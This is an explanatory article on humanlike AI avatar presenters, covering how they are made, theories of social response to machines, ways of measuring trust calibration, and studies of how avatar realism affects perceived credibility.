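# Humanlike AI presenters and whether viewers trust them in proportion to their accuracy

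## What humanlike presenters are and why they might be trusted too much

A humanlike presenter is a synthetic face or voice, or both, that delivers spoken content to a viewer. Organisations use them to teach courses, train staff, read news, give health advice and sell products. The most familiar kind today is the AI avatar. AI software generates its moving image and speech from a script or from the output of a language model (a system that generates text). Psychologists have studied on-screen teaching characters since the 1990s, mostly to find out whether they help people learn. Now that these characters can pass for real people, a further question is whether viewers trust a presenter about as much as its accuracy deserves, or whether a convincing face leads them to accept things they would otherwise have questioned.

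Suppose a two-minute video teaches warehouse staff how to clear a jammed conveyor belt. A synthetic instructor in a high-visibility vest looks into the camera and gives twelve instructions, of which eleven are right. The last tells workers to press the red stop button and then reach in. The button halts the belt but leaves the power connected, so the belt can start again while a hand is inside. The correct step is to cut the supply at the isolator switch and lock it off. A human trainer who was unsure of this step might hesitate, but speech software reads the wrong instruction as fluently as the other eleven.

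This lesson is made up, but safety departments do make videos like it. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Safety Training at Your Workplace* (2025), a podcast episode from the American Society of Safety Professionals, a company's safety director explains how to build avatars that conduct training and have AI tools write the scripts. Tobin warns in *The New Training Gap Safety Leaders Aren’t Watching* (2026) that AI-generated training can look complete but miss the hazards and procedures of a particular site.

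### How such a video is made

To make a clip, the safety manager writes a script of about 300 words or asks a language model for one, which the manager may or may not edit. Text-to-speech software turns the script into audio, and animation software makes a face move in time with it. The manager then puts the clip into a slide deck or a training portal.

Wu (2026), in *Talking Slide Avatars*, documents this route with free software that a single lecturer can run. OpenVoice reads the script aloud and can make the voice sound more like a person in a reference recording. Ditto-TalkingHead then turns the audio and one front-facing portrait into a video of the portrait speaking. Wu recommends clips of 10 to 30 seconds, partly because short clips hide flaws in the animation, so the conveyor lesson would need at least four. Commercial services are easier to use. Synthesia sells avatar videos, and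 its product page *Introducing Assistant* advertises a tool that plans the video with the customer, builds it and has an avatar present it.

The speech program works from the script, the animation program works from the audio, and neither checks whether a sentence is true. If nobody catches the stop-button line in the script, the later stages will only make it look and sound more polished. Because the steps are separate, the mistake is easy to fix by changing the line and running the two programs again. Some newer systems drop this fixed order. *Talker-T2AV* (2026) describes how the match between voice and face suffers in older pipelines because the face software receives finished audio. It generates the two together from text instead, which may look more natural but doesn't make the words more accurate.

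The presenter can also look like someone the viewer knows. Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* reports that paying adult users of Google's Gemini app can make a clone with their own face and voice. The workers' own safety manager could appear to present the conveyor lesson. Google puts a watermark in each video, but ordinary viewers can't see it.

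### Scripted and live presenters

The presenters described so far are scripted and deliver the same words to every viewer. A live presenter listens to the viewer and answers in words that a language model generates on the spot. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) announced one in September 2026, adding a near real-time visual presence to Google's conversational AI. According to MediaPost's *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (2026), the avatar listens, sees and speaks, and Google aims to let companies match its look to their brand. Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API* lets software developers build a photorealistic, lip-synced avatar into their own web products.

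Errors are easier to catch and correct in a scripted lesson than in a live presenter's answers. A supervisor can review the lesson before release, and because every viewer sees the same version, one correction fixes a mistake for all later viewers. A live presenter's answers vary between conversations and usually reach the viewer before anyone else has seen them.

Live presenters also separate the author of the words, the system that generates them and the face that speaks them, roles that a human lecturer combines. *ALIVE* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2025), for example, describes a system built from recordings of a medical imaging course that Wang teaches. Software transcribed the recordings, a language model tidied the transcripts, and an avatar modelled on Wang read them out over the slides. Wang is still the author of these lectures, which the model only edited. But when a student pauses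 the lecture to ask a question, the system searches it for segments of about 20 seconds that are close in meaning to the question, with a penalty for segments far from the moment of the pause. It passes the best matches to a small language model, which writes an answer. A talking head of the instructor can then speak that answer, although no instructor wrote or approved it.

In an early study of ordinary computers, *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested whether people treat the computer or its programmers as the source of its messages. All participants had the same interaction, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. If people normally had an unseen programmer in mind, both groups would have responded alike, so Sundar and Nass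 concluded that people normally treat the computer itself as the source. If that carries over to avatars, the warehouse worker will credit or blame the instructor on the screen and give little thought to whoever wrote the prompt.

### From cartoon tutors to AI avatars

The predecessors of these presenters were cartoon characters. In the mid-1990s, researchers at North Carolina State University built Herman the Bug, an insect who advised children in a game about designing plants for different climates. Herman and his successors became known as pedagogical agents. *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2021) defines such an agent as a humanlike on-screen image meant to guide the learner's attention and help them learn. It reviews two decades of experiments, which on average found some benefit to test scores.

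Islam and colleagues point out that the early characters did not look very real and could draw only on what their programmers had put in. Speech-driven animation has since removed much of the first limit, and language models have removed much of the second. The older experiments therefore apply only partly to present-day avatars, because they tested how people respond to a plainly artificial voice and face. Viewers may not notice that a photorealistic avatar is artificial, or they may feel the unease that almost-human figures are said to cause, known as the uncanny valley.

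### Why a machine might get a social response

Two theories describe how a humanlike presenter affects viewers. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University developed the first in the 1990s, calling it the "media equation" and "computers are social actors". It holds that people apply the social rules they use with each other to machines that show social cues. A social cue is any trace of a human being in the material, such as a voice, a gaze or a gesture. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, stress that people do this mindlessly, behaving as if the computer were a person even though they don't believe it is one.

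The founding experiment, described in Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer presented Stanford students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on that same machine, others on an identical machine in another room. People tend to be kind when they give a teacher their opinion face to face, and the students treated the computer similarly. With ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the machine that had taught them and 4.5 on the other. Reeves and Nass wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", and gave an evolutionary explanation. They argued that for nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly humans, behaved in socially rich ways, so the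 brain has no separate way of handling a machine that does so.

Richard Mayer, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his collaborators applied this idea to education as social agency theory. In *Principles Based on Social Cues in Multimedia Learning*, Mayer (2014) writes that social cues may prime a social response, which leads to deeper processing and then to better test scores. A learner who feels addressed by someone relies on the conventions of conversation, including the assumption that a speaker is trying to be informative, accurate, relevant and concise. That assumption makes the speaker's words seem worth understanding, so the learner tries harder to make sense of them.

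Learners presume, among other things, that a humanlike teacher is trying to be accurate, and this presumption is part of what is supposed to make the teacher effective. But the extra effort learners make might also make them more critical. A worker who thinks hard about the conveyor lesson may be more likely to wonder why nobody mentioned the power supply. Social agency theory does not predict which effect would be stronger.

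### The overtrust argument

Overtrust means trusting or relying on a source more than its reliability warrants. The case for expecting it from humanlike presenters has four premises.

1. Viewers respond socially to humanlike cues, even when they know that a machine is producing them.
2. The cues raise the presenter's credibility. Viewers judge it more expert, honest or well-meaning than they would judge a plainer source of the same words.
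3. Higher credibility raises acceptance of the presenter's false claims as well as its true ones.
4. Viewers seldom get the feedback that would correct them.

If all four hold, making a presenter more humanlike raises trust without raising accuracy, and trust calibration (the match between how much people trust a source and how reliable it is) gets worse.

The first premise rests mainly on the work of Nass and his colleagues, which covers much more than politeness. *Talking body*, a later experiment on humanlike bodies and voices, cites findings that people rated a computer more highly when it was labeled a teammate and preferred computers that flattered them. These findings don't show that people believed what the computers told them. A student who rates a computer kindly out of courtesy may have doubted all 20 of its facts.

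Early evidence suggests that people may trust a presenter more when it seems human. *Social cues in multimedia learning* (Mayer, Sobko and Mautone, 2003) found that learners watching a narrated animation about lightning rated the speaker more positively when the voice was human than when it was synthesised. *Social cues in animated conversational agents* (Louwerse, Graesser and colleagues, 2005) found that people preferred natural-looking agents with natural voices. But people can like a speaker without thinking the speaker is an expert. *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech* (Lee and Nass) gives more direct evidence. Listeners rated a book higher when several synthetic voices praised it than when only one did, although extra synthetic voices, unlike extra human reviewers who agree, don't add evidence that a book is good.

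The argument depends most on the third premise, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that viewers of the conveyor lesson would accept each instruction with a probability of 80% if they read it on a plain slide, and that the synthetic instructor raises this to 90% for every instruction. The average viewer then accepts 9.9 of the eleven correct instructions, up from 8.8, but ten more viewers in every hundred also accept the instruction to reach into a machine that still has power. The benefit would outweigh the harm in most lessons, but it may not in this one. More trust is therefore harmful only when the errors are frequent or serious enough. The premise would be false if credibility mainly made viewers accept true claims, for example because viewers who pay closer attention also notice inconsistencies.

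A recorded presenter cannot see or respond to a viewer's doubt. *The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2021) describes watching a person on a screen as a parasocial interaction, in which the viewer responds to the person but cannot communicate with them. A viewer who doubts something has to stop and look elsewhere. Tests are little help, because a quiz written from the faulty script would mark the stop-button answer as correct. Tobin also observes that quiz scores do not prove that workers can do a task safely. Workers may even learn the wrong lesson on the job, since they can press the button and reach in many times before the belt restarts.

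Asking a live presenter questions may not expose its mistakes, because the answers come from the same system that may have made them. Islam and colleagues instruct their model to stay close to the retrieved lecture segments, and they checked by hand that its answers did so. This guards against the model inventing material, but it also makes an error in the lecture likely to reappear in the answer, spoken by a presenter with the instructor's face.

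### The opposing case

Sceptics of the argument hold that viewers judge a source mainly by how well it performs, and trust a presenter less if they know it is artificial. On this view, the social responses of the 1990s came from people who were new to talking machines.

The main evidence comes from Heyselaar, who repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. She no longer found the effect, as participants gave an average rating of 5.7 both on the computer that had taught them and on the other one. This is hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds socially, regardless of experience. It is less clear that politeness has disappeared. If people had stopped being polite, both ratings should be near the lower of the original figures, but they are near the higher. Heyselaar suggests that people may have been polite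 on both computers because they now assume all computers are connected. However, comparing averages across thirty years and two countries is shaky, so this is at most a reason for caution. Her computer also deliberately had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people talk to language models, argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, which are newer and give stronger cues.

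People seem to act differently when they know their partner is a machine. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people type messages to a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that a person in the next room was replying. Those who believed this showed many more of the behaviours that build a relationship. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision of the original theory that could accommodate this result. Under the revision, people with enough practice develop separate scripts for dealing with machines and stop borrowing the ones they use for each other.

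There is also evidence against social agency theory. *Toward the role of social agency in explaining the personalization effect* (Lindhaus, Bolin and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory's middle step directly. In the first experiment, 66 university students read a text about the human eye that said either "the eye" or "your eye" throughout. A second experiment tested 77 high-school students. Readers found the "your eye" version more like a conversation, but they did not report greater involvement in the task or learn more. Adding a photograph of the supposed author in the first experiment made no difference. The samples were small. Detecting an effect of the expected size, 0.42 standard deviations, would take about 180 people in a simple two-group comparison. A pronoun is also a weaker cue than a speaking face. Still, the experiments show that people can notice a social cue without the further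 response that the theory predicts.

The sceptical view has two halves, and a new warehouse worker who has never cleared a jam has little basis for the first, judging the instructor by its performance. The second, discounting what an artificial instructor says, needs no such knowledge, since a label saying that the instructor is artificial would be enough to prompt it. But a viewer who discounts everything the instructor says will doubt the eleven correct instructions along with the wrong one, which lowers trust without matching it any better to accuracy. To find out which side is right about a given presenter, an experimenter has to plant known errors in a script, vary the face and voice, and count separately the true and false claims that viewers accept.

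## Credibility, trust, reliance and calibration

The experimenter must first define trust, because people use the word for several different things. Credibility is a viewer's judgement that a source is expert, honest and well-meaning. Trust is an attitude in which the viewer expects the source to help. Reliance is behaviour in which the viewer acts on what the source says or adopts it as an answer. An experimenter can learn about these three by questioning and watching the viewer, but trust calibration also depends on how often the source is right.

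### How the four come apart

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from a review of research on how people use automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A worker about to reach into a conveyor is vulnerable, but a student who watches a short animation about lightning for course credit has almost nothing to lose, so the student's "trust" rating may measure credibility instead.

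Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Credibility belongs among the beliefs, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour. Other factors also affect the chain, such as workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own skill.

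This is why each of the four can change without the others. A worker may find the synthetic instructor eerie and doubt that it knows the machine, yet follow its advice because the belt is jammed and nobody else has explained what to do. An experienced colleague may trust the instructor and still clear the jam the old way, out of confidence or habit. A patient may judge an avatar doctor expert and honest but not trust its advice for her own case, because she knows the script doesn't cover her allergy. Calibration can change even when nothing about the viewer does. If the warehouse installs a different conveyor and keeps the old video, the instructions become less accurate while the workers' trust stays the same.

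Trust and reliance also differ in practice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) drew on interviews with students and recordings of them thinking aloud. The students said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They said they had high trust in human experts but relied on them little, apparently because asking a person has social drawbacks that asking a machine doesn't.

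Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how often people follow an AI's recommendations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between the two, with trust ratings accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the AI. Within each of the three explanation conditions, however, the correlation was negative, though in one of them it was too weak to rule out chance. This can happen when groups that trust the AI more on average also follow it more, but the more trusting people within each group follow it less.

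### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three properties of well-placed trust: calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration can fail in either direction. Overtrust leads people to misuse automation, while distrust, which Lee and See define as trust that falls short of what the automation can do, leads to disuse. In an example of overtrust from their review, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

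Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose that three synthetic instructors are right 95%, 75% and 50% of the time, and that a viewer expects them to be right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time. The viewer's average expectation, 75%, is close to the true average of 73%. But the instructors' accuracy varies by 45 points and the viewer's trust by only 10, so the viewer trusts the best instructor too little and the worst far too much.

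Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the source or a particular moment, rather than to the source in general. A worker whose trust has high functional specificity might believe the instructor about freeing a stuck box but not about electrical isolation. A worker whose trust has high temporal specificity would trust the video less when the warehouse changes the conveyor and regain that trust once the safety manager updates the video.

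Specificity is hard to build into a measurement. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that tracks calibration while people use it. The program estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, each from 0 to 1, and reports overtrust when trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold. It cannot observe either quantity directly, so the gap is only as accurate as the estimates. In the trial sessions, the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score rather than evidence about the task. Ding and colleagues concluded that a calibration check should use the evidence itself, because two summary numbers leave too much out.

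According to Lee and See, trust in automation should rest on its performance (what it does, including its track record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A synthetic instructor's face shows none of these directly, so a new worker has to guess at them from how the instructor looks and talks.

### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people to report it. In studies of on-screen teachers, the usual tool is the Agent Persona Instrument, which Ryu and Baylor (2005) developed with three samples of undergraduates in *The Psychometric Structure of Pedagogical Agent Persona*. Learners rate how credible, engaging and human-like the character is and how well it facilitates learning. Ryu and Baylor found that these four ratings reflect two broader impressions, which are how useful the character is as a source of information and how much dealing with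 it feels like dealing with a person. A better face could make an avatar feel more like a person without making it seem more useful, and averaging all the items into one score would hide that difference.

The name of the "facilitating learning" scale can mislead because the scale records learners' opinions of whether the character helped them. These opinions are only loosely related to test results. Schroeder, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Learners Perceptions of Virtual Humans on Learning Transfer*, revised the instrument and sorted learners into two groups by their pattern of ratings. Group membership explained only a small part of the variation in how well learners applied the lesson to new problems.

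The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory is closer to credibility as defined here. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) introduced it in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* for judging unfamiliar experts online. It has 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, each rated on a seven-point scale. Six pairs measure expertise (such as competent–incompetent), four measure integrity (such as honest–dishonest) and four measure benevolence (such as considerate–inconsiderate). In the older sense used by persuasion researchers, credibility meant whatever makes a speaker convincing. Hendriks and colleagues distinguish this from epistemic trustworthiness, which concerns whether a layperson who can't check the facts should defer to a particular expert.

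To test whether the three scales measure different things, Hendriks and colleagues had 137 people rate six possible writers of a blog post on neurology. A medical student in the third semester scored 3.80 on expertise and a well-known professor 6.37, while their integrity scores were much closer, at 4.62 and 4.99. The scales separated less well for misconduct. A researcher whom colleagues had reported for withholding awkward findings scored 2.40 on integrity, but also 2.51 on benevolence, although the description gave no information about his benevolence. He also scored lower on expertise than a neurologist who campaigned for open data, at 4.75 against 5.90. People seem to form a general impression of a source that affects how they rate its individual traits.

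That is a reason for care when using the inventory with avatars, for which it was not designed. During its development, readers saw a blog with the author's photograph blurred so that they would not judge his looks. Later researchers have used it in experiments that vary how realistic an avatar looks. It is also unclear what "honest" means to someone rating a synthetic instructor, since one viewer may be judging the character and another the company that wrote the script.

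The most common questionnaire for measuring trust is the Trust between People and Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000). Respondents rate 12 statements such as "I am confident in the AI", of which seven express trust and five distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all 12. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this method by showing 1,485 Americans staged videos of an automated vehicle and a chatbot, one performing well and the other badly. Treating trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale fitted the answers poorly, and treating them as separate factors fitted better, though one measure of fit still missed its target. The two correlated at −0.70, so people who trust more usually distrust less, but not always. A viewer can think an avatar is probably right and still be wary of it, but averaging the 12 answers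 would show only moderate trust.

The failing chatbot in those videos claimed that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000, which anyone can tell is wrong. A new worker who hears that the red button makes the conveyor safe doesn't know enough to judge whether that is true, and a questionnaire can record only the doubts the worker has.

### Measures of behaviour

People also fill in questionnaires after the event. *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans* (2020) found that the quality of a character's voice changed trust but not learning, and notes that such reflective ratings may miss what people do in the moment. Many experimenters therefore have people answer a question, show them advice, and let them answer again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a similar sequence.

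The simplest measures are the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the advice, and the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis object that neither tells good reliance from bad. A person who switches every time will score the same whether the adviser is always right or always wrong. To separate the cases, the experimenter has to know the correct answers and look at what happens when the advice contradicts the person's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes:

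| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Researchers turn these outcomes into two proportions, both of which are high for someone who judges advice well. When AI advice contradicts people's own answers, relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice they reject, and relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice they follow.

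The table leaves out people who already agreed with the advice. Under an older way of counting, a worker who has always believed that the stop button is enough, and then hears the instructor say so, counts as over-relying even though the instructor didn't change the worker's mind. But hearing the mistake repeated may make the worker surer of it, which a record of answers alone would miss. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked people to rate their confidence on a slider from 0% to 100% before and after each conversation. These ratings also show when people keep their answer but become much less sure of it.

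Lessons pose a further difficulty, because a beginner often has no first answer to give. An experimenter could require a guess, but that might make the worker wary. To isolate the presenter's effect, it is probably better to give a second group of workers the same words as plain text and compare how many in each group accept the false instruction.

Behaviour isn't a pure measure of trust either, because people also follow advice when they are tired, in a hurry or under orders. This matters less for overtrust in the practical sense, since a worker who reaches into the conveyor is in the same danger whether or not they trusted the advice.

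### Why a higher rating does not show overtrust

Researchers cannot tell from trust ratings alone whether a presenter's realism causes overtrust. Suppose that viewers give a plain presenter an average trust rating of 4.6 out of 7 and a realistic one 5.4, with both speaking the same script. If the script was entirely correct, viewers trusted the plain presenter too little and realism reduced that error, but if half the script was false, the same 0.8-point increase would worsen overtrust.

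Even if researchers know the script's accuracy, they can't compare it directly with a trust rating of 5.4 out of 7, because the rating doesn't translate into a percentage of correct claims. They can instead ask viewers how many of the twelve instructions they think are right and compare that estimate with the true number. They can also vary the accuracy, as Jones and colleagues did with advisers that were right always, half the time or never, and see whether trust changes with it. This tests resolution without converting ratings into percentages. Separately counting the true and false claims that viewers accept is even more informative.

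### A worked example

In this invented example, a viewer accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones from a plain presenter, and 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones from a realistic presenter. Is the viewer worse at telling true from false with the realistic presenter, or just more willing to believe?

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates discrimination from bias. It assumes that claims vary in how plausible they seem to the viewer, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that the viewer accepts any claim whose plausibility passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of true and of false claims, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues,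 2026) applies both measures to people who receive advice from AI. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting the advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it.

The formulas are

d′ = z(hits) − z(false acceptances)

c = −0.5 × (z(hits) + z(false acceptances))

where hits is the share of true claims accepted, and z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A share of 50% gives zero, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones.

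For the plain presenter, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and c is −0.5 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about −0.29. For the realistic presenter, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.60) is 0.253, so d′ is 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03, and c is −0.5 × (1.282 + 0.253), or about −0.77.

| Invented figures | Plain presenter | Realistic presenter |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 90% |
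| False claims accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.77 |

The viewer has become much readier to believe both true and false claims, but their ability to tell the two apart has barely changed. Someone who looked only at the false claims would see acceptance rise by half and might wrongly conclude that the realistic face had impaired the viewer's judgement, when it had lowered their threshold for believing any claim.

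Whether this change amounts to overtrust depends on how much of the script is true. If half the claims are false, the share the viewer accepts rises from 60% to 75%, further above the 50% that are true, so calibration gets worse. In a script like the conveyor lesson, with eleven true instructions out of twelve, acceptance rises from about 77% to 88%, closer to the 92% that are true, so calibration improves even though the viewer has changed in the same way. If all errors are equally serious, the realistic presenter leads to more correct judgements whenever over two thirds of the claims are true.

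Errors are rarely equally harmful, though. In the conveyor lesson, the realistic presenter leads each viewer to accept, on average, 1.1 more true instructions, but also adds 0.2 acceptances of the false one. The realistic presenter therefore does more harm than good if believing the false instruction is more than 5.5 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, which is very likely here.

Overtrust and poor discrimination are different faults, and a viewer can have either without the other. If a source is right 60% of the time and a viewer accepts 60% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones, overall acceptance matches accuracy, so there is no overtrust on average. But the viewer is not telling true claims from false ones at all, and d′ is zero. If a source is right half the time and a viewer accepts 99% of its true claims and 70% of its false ones, the viewer discriminates well, with a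 d′ of 1.80, but overtrusts the source, accepting about 85% of what it says. More caution would help the second viewer. Caution alone would make the first viewer reject more true claims along with the false ones, so that viewer needs some way of checking them.

A real experiment also needs many false claims. If a viewer accepts all or none of the claims of one kind, z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it in measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. For a worker who accepts all eleven true instructions in the conveyor lesson, the corrected d′ is 1.06 if the worker also accepts the false one and 2.41 if not. A single response shouldn't change the result that much, so a script with one planted error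 reveals little about any one viewer's discrimination.

### The cost of undertrust

Suppose the safety manager has corrected the script, so the synthetic instructor now correctly tells workers to cut the power at the isolator and lock it off. A worker who thinks the instructor looks fake may ignore the warning and lose a hand. By the invented figures above, 20 in every 100 workers would disregard the warning from the plain presenter, compared with 10 in every 100 from the realistic one. Counting only the false claims that viewers accept would miss this difference.

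Trusting AI advice too little can be a larger problem than trusting it too much. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting manipulated videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly contradicted people's judgement, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases, and when it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 80%. Correct contradictions made up 21% of all cases and wrong ones 13%. So out of every 1,000 cases, people rejected correct advice in about 139 and followed wrong advice in about 26.

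With those averages, the formulas give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly +0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards rejecting advice in general. If something moved their bias to zero without improving their discrimination, they would accept about 51 more pieces of good advice and about 28 more pieces of bad advice per 1,000 cases. The advice in these datasets came as labels and probabilities, without a face or voice, and most of the people had their own opinion to defend. Someone watching a lesson on an unfamiliar machine usually has no such opinion, and may start out much more willing to believe what they are told.

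## Realistic faces and perceived credibility

The overtrust argument depends on humanlike cues raising a presenter's credibility, and the face is the most visible cue. Avatar software can give the conveyor lesson either a cartoon instructor or a nearly photographic one. If the argument is right, viewers should find the more realistic instructor more expert, honest or well-meaning, even when both read the same script. But a face can also be realistic enough to disturb people, which is an old reason to expect the reverse.

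### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until the likeness is close but imperfect. Affinity then gives way to unease, and returns only when the robot is almost indistinguishable from a healthy person. Mori called this dip in affinity the uncanny valley. One of his examples was an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold when shaken. He expected movement to deepen the dip, so a talking avatar with slightly wrong lip movements should be more unsettling than a still portrait of the same face.

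Researchers still disagree about the cause. Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, describe three explanations:

- Perceptual mismatch. Some features of the figure are more realistic than others, such as lifelike skin around a stiff mouth. A consistent cartoon should cause no unease.
- Uncertain category. The viewer can't decide whether the figure is a person or an artefact, and the indecision is unpleasant.
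- Threat avoidance. People evolved to avoid bodies that depart from the normal human form, because such departures can signal danger.

The best advice for a safety manager whose avatar instructor looks creepy depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is a mismatch between a realistic face and a stiff mouth, a plainer face might help. If the cause is uncertainty about whether the instructor is human, it might be enough to tell workers at the start that it is an avatar. If the cause is an evolved response to faces that look ill, telling them would do little.

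Mori was writing about affinity, however, and viewers can believe a presenter they find creepy. *The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust* (Canales, Roble and Neff, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people received advice from either a filmed person or an animated character. People rated the character as eerier, but only the text of the advice changed their opinions. In a similar experiment with a longer medical scenario, an animated doctor slightly increased people's intention to follow the advice.

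The curve also may not dip where Mori put it. Canales and colleagues summarise two rating studies that used several levels of realism and found curves with opposite shapes. McDonnell and colleagues changed an avatar's rendering in ten steps, and viewers found the most abstract and the most realistic versions the most appealing and trustworthy, much as Mori would predict. Fleming and colleagues blended scanned faces with film-style cartoon versions of them, and viewers preferred the blends in the middle. Perceptual mismatch might explain the difference, because blending changes a face's shape along with its surface, whereas changing the rendering can put a cartoon surface on a realistic shape.

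### Realistic and cartoon science presenters

Baake and colleagues expected viewers to trust a cartoon more than a realistic avatar, because earlier research had linked high realism to discomfort and because science videos for the public often have an informal, stylised look. They used HeyGen, a commercial video generator, to make four one-minute videos with a male or female presenter who was either highly realistic or cartoon-like. All four presenters read the same script about gene therapy for colour blindness, which reported real research. In early 2024, 491 people in Germany each watched one video and rated the presenter on the Muenster inventory, using five-point scales instead of the original seven-point ones. Nobody told them beforehand that the presenter was artificial.

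The result contradicted the hypothesis. Realistic presenters scored higher on all three parts of the inventory, while male presenters scored higher only on expertise.

| Rating | Variation explained by realism | Variation explained by the avatar's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 1.1% (p = 0.037) | 1.9% (p = 0.007) |
| Integrity | 2.6% (p = 0.002) | no clear effect (p = 0.108) |
| Benevolence | 4.1% (p < 0.001) | no clear effect (p = 0.592) |

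The percentages are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, excluding variation due to the other factors. The realism effects correspond to differences of roughly 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, which are small or fairly small.

Realism's effect on perceived expertise is the weakest of the three, and it may come from a single video. The cartoon woman received 3.44 out of 5 for expertise, well below the others, but the cartoon man received 3.91, the highest score of all four presenters. Realism therefore made the woman seem more expert but not the man, though a test of that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). There is better evidence that a realistic face makes a presenter seem honest and kind, although viewers can't judge a scriptwriter's intentions from an avatar's face.

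Because there was only one video for each combination, it is hard to be sure that realism caused any of these differences. HeyGen generated the cartoon presenters from still images, so they may have moved less smoothly as well as looking less real. Baake and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness, attractiveness and facial symmetry might have differed. Many viewers also answered "don't know" to some items, and the analysis of each rating leaves out roughly a fifth of the sample. In interviews before the experiment, people had found it particularly hard to judge the integrity of a video avatar.

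The experiment doesn't refute the uncanny valley either. It tested only two levels of realism, so it couldn't detect a dip between or beyond them. Viewers rated the "highly realistic" presenters only 2.90 out of 5 for realism and the cartoons 2.07. Both may therefore lie on the slope before the valley, where Mori also expected more realism to help. Baake and colleagues mention this possibility.

Nor do these ratings show overtrust, since the script reported real findings and the experiment had no second version with errors in it.

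### Doctors and health counsellors

Canales and colleagues chose a situation in which trust would matter more. They asked 66 people to imagine that a scan had found a possibly cancerous lump in their kidney and that they needed a second opinion. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset and interviewed three virtual doctors about their skills, their principles and how they balanced patients' needs with their own interests. Artists had made each doctor in a realistic style, a caricatured style and one in between, and each participant met one doctor in each style. An actor supplied each doctor's voice and movements, which were the same in every style.

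Style had no significant effect on ratings of the doctors' ability, integrity or overall trustworthiness. It did affect ratings of benevolence, though comparisons between pairs of styles were inconclusive. The realistic doctors tended to score lowest, which is the opposite of what Baake and colleagues found. When participants had to choose a doctor, they picked the in-between style more often than chance. Asked why, 44 of the 66 mentioned qualifications or the quality of the answers, and three mentioned features of the avatar. Some had not noticed that the doctors differed in style.

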